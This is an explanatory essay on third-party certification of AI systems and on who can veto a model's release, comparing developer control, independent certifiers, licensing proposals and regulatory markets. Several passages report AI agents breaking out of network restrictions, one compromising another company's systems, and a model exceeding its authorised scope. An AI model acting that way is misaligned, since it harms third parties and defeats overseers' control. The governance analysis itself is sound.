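# Third-party certification of AI systems and who holds the final veto over release

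## Who can stop an AI release, and by what means

In third-party certification, an inspector independent of the company that built an AI system examines it against a written standard and states whether it passes. Other industries have long worked this way. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains face stricter outside scrutiny than AI systems do, and they want independent auditors to close the gap.

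The people who inspect an AI system need not be the ones who decide whether to release it. The final veto is the power to stop a release without being overridden by any other party to the decision. It could belong to the company that built the system, an independent certifier, a public authority, or the organisation that will use the system. In 2026 the company usually holds it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) concludes that at most leading laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". There is at least one large exception. In June 2026 the United States government forced two models out of use within hours.

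### The parties and their work

A developer is the company that trains an AI model and first offers it to others. Brundage and colleagues also count as developers firms that greatly extend an existing model, for instance by training it further or connecting it to new tools. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, such as a hospital, a bank or a software firm. Release means making a model available outside the company that built it. Internal deployment means using it inside that company, whether or not the model is later released.

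An evaluator is an outside body that tests or reviews a model and reports its findings, with or without a verdict. A certifier examines a system or a company against a standard and passes or fails it. A public authority is a government body with legal powers, though it does not always use them. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, acted as evaluators when, according to Brundage and colleagues, they tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

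Evaluation, audit, certification and licensing have quite different consequences, though people often use the terms loosely. An evaluation measures, for example, how good a model is at breaking into computer networks. An audit examines the company's records, technology and claims to establish whether it ran its tests as it said and followed its own rules. Certification compares the findings with a standard and ends in a pass or a fail. Under licensing, releasing the model is illegal unless a public authority permits it.

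The word "evaluation" can mislead because AI companies and risk-management standards use it differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework from those standards, in which "risk analysis" estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, and "risk evaluation" judges whether that risk is acceptable. Deployment decisions belong to the risk evaluation stage. AI companies generally use "evaluation" to mean measurement. A company can therefore truthfully report that outsiders helped evaluate its model even if none of them had any part in deciding whether the risk was worth taking.

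### What an outsider may have the power to do

Outside powers run from weak to strong roughly as follows.

1. See documents: the outsider reads test results, safety policies or records of decisions.
2. Test the model: the outsider runs its own experiments, perhaps with more access than customers get.
3. Advise privately: the outsider tells the developer what it found, and the developer may ignore the advice.
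4. Publish a verdict: customers, insurers and courts learn of the finding, so ignoring it has a price.
5. Withhold a certificate: the developer cannot claim to have passed.
6. Block release: the model stays inside until the outsider agrees.
7. Order withdrawal: the developer must take back a model that people already use.

The scale ranks parties only by their power over a model's release, not by how much they know about the model. An evaluator with months of access may only be able to advise, while a ministry that has never tested the model may be able to order it off the market.

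In most current practice, developers decide what access outside assessors get. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three uses for these assessors: confirming the developer's own tests, trying different methods on the same safety claims, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. It says that outside assessments complement a company's internal governance but do not replace it, and it describes developers as choosing when to engage assessors and how deep the assessment goes, based on what they expect to be useful.

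Withholding a certificate is the hardest power to classify, because its strength depends on rules the certifier doesn't control. If release doesn't require a certificate, the developer can release without one and accept some embarrassment. If large customers insist on a certificate, the developer loses those customers but can still sell to everyone else. The refusal becomes a veto only where a law or a binding contract forbids release without the certificate. Even then the veto may not be final, because a minister might have the right to grant an exemption, or the developer might take the same model to a more lenient certifier.

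Six American companies agreed on 3 December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's account of a White House statement. The account mentions no power for the auditor to block anything. Three days earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, had asked for the US government to have authority to halt development of models too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

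According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a California state report of 16 November recommends that licensed private organisations test models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. State officials, rather than the testers, would have the power to halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could then go to court. The state has no such power today, and the legislature would have to create it.

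### One model, from the end of training to a customer's use

A hypothetical model called Tern illustrates when each power to stop a release could apply. Its developer has just finished training it. Perhaps a few hundred people know what Tern can do, and all of them work for the developer. Whoever is named in the company's safety framework decides whether to proceed. This framework is the company's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to develop and release a model. A certifier whose mandate begins at release cannot block Tern at this stage.

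The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's engineers let Tern write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Harm can already reach outsiders at this stage. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. A veto over release would not have applied to any of this. Partly for that reason, Amodei's proposal also covers stages before release. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a report in the Greek technology press, describes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a highly capable model to improve later ones, and a power to block training when capabilities outpace safeguards. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait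 on its own.

The developer then offers Tern to a few dozen chosen partners in a limited release. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary government review just before this step. According to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, developers can give the government up to 30 days with a model before partners receive it, and the total delay before public release can be longer because the public usually gets access after the partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists now need government approval, though the White House calls participation voluntary. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that a developer and the government could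 keep a model among themselves and a few partners indefinitely, so Tern might never go beyond limited release.

At general release, anyone can subscribe to Tern or, if the developer publishes the model itself, download it. A compulsory certificate or a power to block release has its full effect at this point, because release gives access to people the developer has never vetted.

Finally, a hospital considering Tern for drafting letters to patients can refuse to use it. That decision applies only to the hospital. It doesn't stop a nearby clinic from using Tern, or a criminal from using it to attack the hospital's own computers. If the hospital does adopt Tern, it can't rely indefinitely on an earlier approval. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the models and the software around them. The version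 the hospital uses in spring may differ in relevant ways from the one a certifier approved in autumn.

### Why some releases cannot be undone

Whether anyone can stop Tern after general release depends on who has its weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. With hosted access, the developer keeps control of the weights and customers send requests to its service, so withdrawing the model means switching off the service.

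On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everybody (Mitchell, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Within three weeks, the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and both models were back on Anthropic's own platforms and on cloud services, with a group of US organisations regaining Mythos 5 before others did (GovCon Wire, *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Switching off a service prevents further use but does not undo what users have already done with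 the model.

An order to withdraw a model achieves little once its weights are published. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, in Tom's Hardware, notes that customers can run such models on infrastructure they control and modify them for their own purposes. The order would take down the developer's copy and leave every other copy running, including copies from which someone has removed the safeguards. Theft of the weights has much the same result, and no release decision guards against it. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude more generally that where a decision is irreversible, control exists only if someone can prevent it beforehand. For a model with published weights, nearly everything therefore depends on the decision before release.

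### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority belongs to the party whose judgment the others follow in practice. Different parties can hold the two kinds of authority, and American policy in the summer of 2026 is a good example.

The June executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, as the law firm Jenner & Block confirms in *New AI Executive Order*. Formal authority over release therefore stayed with developers. During the drafting, according to the legal publication Lawfare, some had worried that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice. The directive against Anthropic came ten days after the order was signed. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that two weeks later, when OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready for the public, the government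 asked for a staggered release. Under this arrangement, the government would approve access customer by customer. OpenAI complied and began with a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for general release.

The Center for American Progress describes this sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, whose title states its conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary *What Should Be Done*, published in June 2026, had already reached the same conclusion. The Center is an advocacy organisation and a severe critic of the administration, and it infers from timing that OpenAI gave way because of what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI may have had other reasons,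 such as the government's importance as a customer. Whatever the motive, the government's preferred release plan went ahead instead of OpenAI's.

This kind of authority has a weak basis, however. Another article at Just Security objects that a voluntary regime cannot bind developers who don't want to be bound, who are the ones a safety regime most needs to reach. There is also no public rule to check a refusal against. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that, as of mid-October, the administration had still not published its framework and it was unclear which models the framework covered.

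A body can also have formal authority without real control. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse. FINMA used many of them and voiced concerns for years, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An AI certifier could end up in a similar position for a different reason. If it had a legal veto but no means of testing a model itself, it would probably approve whatever the developer's own results supported, so the developer would still decide in practice.

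### Two ways of being wrong

Whoever decides can mistakenly approve an unsafe system, which is a false clearance, or refuse one that is safe enough, which is a false refusal. If Tern can help an amateur break into a power company and the certifier passes it, that is a false clearance. If Tern is harmless and the certifier holds it back for six months over a faulty test, the hospital goes without a useful tool and the developer loses that time to its rivals.

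A false clearance is easier to detect than a wrongful refusal, because an accident may expose it, while a refused model is rarely used in ways that could show it was safe. The June directive raises the same difficulty. Anthropic described the underlying problem as a narrow one, involving a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. On that evidence, an outsider cannot tell whether the government averted a danger or took a safe enough product away from its users. The severity of either error also varies by case. A false clearance can be partly corrected while the model is hosted, but it is close to permanent once the weights are public.

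The four candidates for the final veto compare as follows.

| Candidate | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own training, internal deployment and release; later, hosted access | Copies of published or stolen weights; a rival's release of a similar model |
| Certifier | Release, where law or contract makes the certificate a condition | Release where the certificate is optional; internal deployment, unless its mandate extends that far |
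| Public authority | Whatever its legal powers cover: release, hosted access and, under some proposals, training | Copies of published weights; developers beyond its jurisdiction; under a voluntary scheme, a developer who declines to cooperate |
| Deployer | Its own use of the system, at any time | Use by anyone else; internal deployment at the developer; the release itself |

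## The view that the developer should decide

Developers hold the final veto over most releases today, and the first argument for leaving it with them is that they know their models better than outsiders do. A developer chose its model's training data, has followed the model throughout training, and can test it at any time, while outsiders see what the developer shows them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three researchers from outside OpenAI investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had a total of six days on site and so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

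The developer is also usually the first to see a danger. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, reported on tests of Astra, a model the company had not yet released. OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. A certifier who begins work when a finished model arrives would have learned of this much later.

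Developers can also act quickly on what they learn. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 about a company statement from November, describes a system called Control Room that lets OpenAI cut off further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An outside body could act as quickly only if OpenAI gave it access to the same system.

Finally, the developer bears the consequences of the release decision. It faces lawsuits and loses customers if it releases a harmful model, and it loses sales to rivals if it holds back a safe one, so it has reason to avoid both mistakes. Defenders of this view can add that an outside veto would weaken this incentive, because a developer with a certificate can blame the certifier.

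The argument from responsibility is the weakest of these. A company can lose no more than it owns, while the harm from its model has no such limit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the "severe harm" it is meant to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few companies could pay for a loss of that size, and most of the victims would have had no say in the release. A needless delay also hurts the developer within weeks, whereas the harm from a dangerous release may fall on others or never occur.

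The developer is also not always the first to see danger. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

A developer's inside knowledge does not always settle how dangerous its model is. When Anthropic (2026) explained its February revision of its safety framework, it admitted that in some cases it could not tell whether a model had crossed one of the framework's thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. More powerful models tend to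 be available by the time such a study ends.

Even if a developer measured its model perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether other people should bear the remaining risk. Good measurements are a reason to rely on the developer's figures, but they don't give the developer any special standing to make that decision for others, so advocates of developer control need a separate argument for it.

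### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, leaves the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Company experts assess the risks of Anthropic's models and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report then goes to the two officers, who make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. After approving the report, they promptly inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

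There is one exception. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risks that other developers' systems already create, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either could refuse. Both are part of Anthropic's own governance, though the Trust is the closest the procedure comes to an outside check. The strength of this exception depends largely on who judges whether the role was "major", and judgment calls about interpreting the policy fall to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people the exception is supposed to restrain.

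Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and does not tie them to releases. Suppose that Tern, the hypothetical model from the previous section, belonged to Anthropic and was ready between two reports. If Anthropic judged Tern significantly more capable than the models it had already analysed in public, it would have to publish an analysis of Tern's risks when it released the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves such decisions, but the clause that brings in the board and the Trust covers Risk Reports and does not mention these shorter analyses.

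Outside reviewers have no vote at any stage. Anthropic must commission an external review only when the Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the company's conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review. In February, Anthropic wrote that its current models did not yet require an external review, although it was running pilots.

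When a review takes place, the reviewers receive the nearly unredacted report within a week of its going to the board and the Trust. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the two executives have ordinarily approved the report. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, if they leave out confidential information. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this. A separate third-party check, roughly once a year, covers only whether the company followed its own procedures.

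Anthropic does not treat this arrangement as ideal. The same policy recommends that third parties eventually govern all the leading developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. The present procedure would therefore serve only until third parties can make those judgments.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

OpenAI concentrates the decision further. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from different departments reviews the test results and safeguards for each model that OpenAI's framework covers. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose stronger ones. The chief executive, or a designee, then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms and can decide without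 the group's participation, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying it.

After a decision is made, OpenAI's board may reverse it or order a different course, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand reports. The final veto therefore belongs to the board rather than the chief executive. However, a release does not have to wait for the board to consider it, so the model may already be out by the time the directors notice a problem and act.

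OpenAI decides whether to use outside testing. It works with third parties if it judges that a model warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group may also ask for independent expert opinions, which become part of the evidence the group considers.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sounds stricter, but OpenAI determines which levels of risk are acceptable. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers far smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced it. OpenAI "may solicit" outside expertise but is not required to. The details of who decides on deployment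 are in the Preparedness Framework.

That older framework is due for replacement. Constantin (2026) reported the rewrite on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but the new version does not seem to have appeared yet. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version between 7 October and 9 November. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it believes should be required before a major training run continues. The decision clauses of April 2025 are still the latest that OpenAI is known to have published.

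Google DeepMind also judges its own models. Its framework centres on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model's abilities could pose a severe threat. In a September 2025 revision, Google DeepMind (2025) described assessments in which it identifies risks, analyses what a model can do and explicitly determines whether the risk is acceptable. The company applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain fields. These changes affect what the company looks for and when it starts to act, but the company still decides whether the risk is acceptable.

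### What the September pledges let outsiders do

The leading American developers promised outsiders a larger role on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Neither account mentions a power to refuse a release. A company that ignored its auditor would be breaking a promise that no one could enforce in court.

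Anthropic had made a more ambitious pledge earlier that month. It would take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with the same access as an employee. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Such access would close much of the gap in knowledge between a developer and its inspectors, since employees can read code, follow internal discussions and question colleagues. It would not give evaluators a veto, though, because most employees can't stop a release either.

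OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. All are research organisations that study the safety of AI models.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | "Agreed access", narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
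| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Six weeks on site; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the primary audience, but Goodfire will also publish findings |

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, and that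 it expects to deepen the arrangement. Thezvi considers the assessors well chosen and their work valuable, but insists that the September pledge remains unmet.

The assessors can respond to a bad finding by publishing it. Apollo plans two reports, and OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material but not to drop a conclusion merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for setting the scope of the work, resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results, but none for delaying or refusing a release.

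In one respect the pilot reaches further than a veto over release would, because its assessors concentrate on training and internal use, the stages at which OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had a similar scope. Developers shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, and they approved which non-public details METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, independently of public releases. A series of such reviews could show whether a company is becoming more careful, but it might not produce a verdict on Tern before Tern went on sale.

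### When the companies held back in 2026

This view requires developers to be capable of restraint, and the events of 2026 show that they are. OpenAI interrupted its training twice that year. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, for models on their way to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to gain limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

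Anthropic delayed the start of training for new advanced models by six weeks. It said the decision was independent of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch.

OpenAI also restricted what it released. On 1 September it placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model to get that label. OpenAI said that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the company released the model anyway, but said that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

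The strongest evidence in the developers' favour is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October. OpenAI shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The case fits the argument from inside knowledge because the developer found the fault with its own tests before release and gave up a flagship product for the time being. The sacrifice was limited, since OpenAI's website lists two other models from the same series, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

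The training pauses are more ambiguous. OpenAI paused in August after the attack on Hugging Face, and again in September after an escape from its network controls. It was already under political pressure, having staggered the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. Its leaders may have paused because they were worried about safety, because they expected harsher treatment from the government if they continued, or for both reasons. The public evidence doesn't show which, and only the worry about safety would be likely to survive a change in the political climate.

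According to InfoCom, OpenAI itself complains that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It wants common standards so that companies that take more precautions don't fall behind. This argument is awkward for anyone who wants each developer to decide alone, because it implies that the more careful a developer is, the further it falls behind.

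### When the companies changed their own rules

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

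Anthropic's published explanation of the change adds two practical reasons. The company might be unable to implement alone the safeguards it had outlined for more capable models, and the US government had shown little interest in requiring them of all developers. Anthropic considered defining the future safeguards so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Admitting openly that a promise may be impossible to keep has some merit. Still, the company made the promise, judged whether it could keep it, and released itself from it, and no outsider had the authority to object.

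The later revisions went in different directions. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request external reviews and to approve the reviewers. It also said explicitly that it might pause even where no rule required it to, and the six-week delay came after the old commitment was gone. A developer with discretion can therefore be more cautious than its rules require, but outsiders can't count on it. Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust.

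In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and that it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. Astra reached that level in 2026, before OpenAI had updated the framework. OpenAI labeled Astra Critical and set out the safeguards it required in the same announcement. It may well have chosen the right safeguards, but it wrote the standard and judged its own model against it when a release was only days away.

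### The releases that nobody stopped

The known pauses and withheld models are cases in which a company decided to stop and the decision became public. They don't show how often someone inside a company argued for stopping and was overruled. OpenAI has committed to documenting its Safety Advisory Group's decisions, and employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendations. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of its staff. Outsiders mostly see the published reasons for releases that went ahead, so the public record could look much the same whether OpenAI's leadership overruled the group five times in 2026 or not at all.

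In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI, and he blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro. No court has yet tested these allegations. If even a fraction of them hold up, OpenAI had reason to consider pausing training far more often than the two times it paused.

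Harm that has not yet surfaced also distorts the record. Releasing a model that should have stayed inside the company looks like a sound decision until someone misuses it, and investigators may never trace the damage back to the model. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, may have been safe enough to release with tighter restrictions. If so, OpenAI's most impressive act of restraint was a false refusal, but nobody outside the company has the test results needed to check.

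## The view that an independent certifier should have a veto

OpenAI wrote the standard it used to place GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level, and it stood to profit from the release. Supporters of an independent veto object to that arrangement even if OpenAI judged correctly. They argue that a company that profits from a release has a stake in the test results, and that its customers can't tell whether a pass was honest. They want a separate body to examine the model, and the law to forbid release until that body issues a certificate.

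*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, begins with a case from medicine. In 1937, the American drug company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, mainly to treat children with strep throat. The company's laboratory had approved the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested the drug for toxicity until doctors reported deaths. An American Medical Association laboratory then found that it contained a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The case supports compulsory testing more directly than outside testing, because Massengill's chemists could have run a toxicity test themselves. Still, it illustrates how a seller who chooses its own tests may check only whether customers will like the product.

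The certifier must also be able to refuse. Buyers learn nothing from a certificate that every applicant receives, and they learn little if a developer can release a model that failed and keep quiet about the failure. If refusal keeps a model off the market, the developer earns nothing from it until it convinces a sceptical certifier. *Certified Safe* expects this to lead developers to disclose safety information they now keep to themselves and to invest in better tests. Requiring every developer to have a certificate would also partly answer OpenAI's complaint that its pauses in 2026 put it at a disadvantage, at least against rivals subject to the law.

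### Approval before training and before release

Approval regulation is a form of licensing in which the regulator decides based on experiments, sometimes before a firm may develop the product. *Certified Safe* adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) procedure for certifying new types of aircraft. It gives the veto to an imaginary government agency, the Federal AI Administration, rather than to a private certifier. But it describes in unusual detail what a certificate that can be refused would involve, and a licensed private inspector could carry out most of the steps. Tern would go through them as follows.

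1. Compute report: the developer tells the agency how much computation it plans to use in training. The process applies above 10^26 operations, though the agency may include somewhat smaller models or models with unusual designs.
2. Training authorisation: the developer submits Tern's design and training data, a timetable, its safety measures, the security of its data centres, and predictions of Tern's abilities at set points in training. A board of agency officials and independent experts checks all this. Training may not start without its approval.
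3. Training: the developer tests Tern at each of those points. If Tern is more capable than predicted, the developer must revise its forecasts and may have to add safeguards, and the board can halt training. Meanwhile the agency draws up a "certification basis", the list of requirements that Tern must meet, and the developer plans experiments to show that it meets them.
4. Evidence: the developer runs the experiments and argues that the results satisfy each requirement. The agency has full access to the model. It repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without revealing the sample in advance, and may run tests of its own.
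5. Decision: if the board cannot verify a requirement, it asks for more evidence or finds that Tern fails. The developer may then change Tern, which means repeating many of the tests, or ask for permission to offer it for narrower uses. Once Tern meets every requirement, the agency issues a card listing the conditions of deployment, and any other deployment is illegal.
6. After release: the developer reports incidents and keeps testing. The agency inspects, and it can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certification.

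A negative finding can therefore stop Tern before training, during it or before release. The developer has a reason to forecast capabilities honestly early on, because predicting too much means paying for unnecessary safeguards and predicting too little risks a pause. The deployment card also covers internal use, although *Certified Safe* concedes that a firm might secretly use an uncertified model in-house.

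The certification basis is the hardest part to transfer from aircraft to AI. FAA rules can be very precise. For example, the power supply for emergency lights must last at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. Nobody has a comparable list for AI models, and *Certified Safe* doesn't attempt one. It suggests that early versions might rely more on broad principles while regulators gain experience. The first refusals would then depend heavily on the board's judgment, and a developer could reasonably complain that it couldn't have known in advance what would count as a pass.

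### A market in licensed regulators

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic doubt that governments can develop the necessary technical methods themselves. They argue that legislatures are too slow to write technical rules for AI and that public agencies lack the incentives to invent new inspection tools. AI companies have the expertise, but they direct it at goals their own managers set. Hadfield and Clark first proposed an alternative in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They gave a later account in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), and a law journal published a revised version in 2026.

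Hadfield and Clark propose having private firms compete to regulate AI companies. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. To get a licence, a firm must show that its methods achieve those results. AI companies must hire a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch. The regulator writes the detailed requirements and monitors its clients, perhaps with its own AI tools, and the government authorises it to collect fines or impose requirements. The government also checks the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that doesn't achieve them. Because all licensed regulators must meet the same public goals, Hadfield and Clark expect them to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency.

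The 2026 version gives an example involving biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every developer of frontier models must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A licensing agency made up of experts would assess whether these companies' work "warrants high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins.

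If the government authorised a regulator to hold Tern back until its developer fixed a flaw, that power would amount to a veto. But the right to switch regulators would weaken it, because the developer could take Tern to another regulator. For a refusal to be final, the law would have to make it binding on the other regulators or forbid the developer to switch while the refusal stands.

The market might also be too small. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could oversee five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies. Frontier AI has far fewer companies; six signed the White House accord in September. Five or ten regulators for six developers would save the government no work, and each regulator would depend on one or two clients. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models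 regulatory markets mathematically, raises the question of whether new private regulators could survive without AI companies buying them. The proposal looks more promising for AI in hiring or banking, where regulators would have many potential clients, than for frontier models.

Even a well-designed market needs government supervision. *Certified Safe* cites American commercial aviation, with two deaths since 2010 on more than ten million flights a year, as evidence that approval works. That count leaves out two crashes abroad of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Hadfield and Clark treat the crashes as a warning, because FAA oversight was badly underfunded and relied extensively on Boeing to certify its own systems. The crashes are evidence against self-assessment, as supporters of an outside veto would expect. They also show that a certifier's legal power to refuse approval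 is of little use if it leaves the checking to the company.

### Europe's partial veto

The European Union has enacted a certifier's veto, although it covers few systems and is not yet in force. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk AI system. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. In some cases a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must carry out the assessment.

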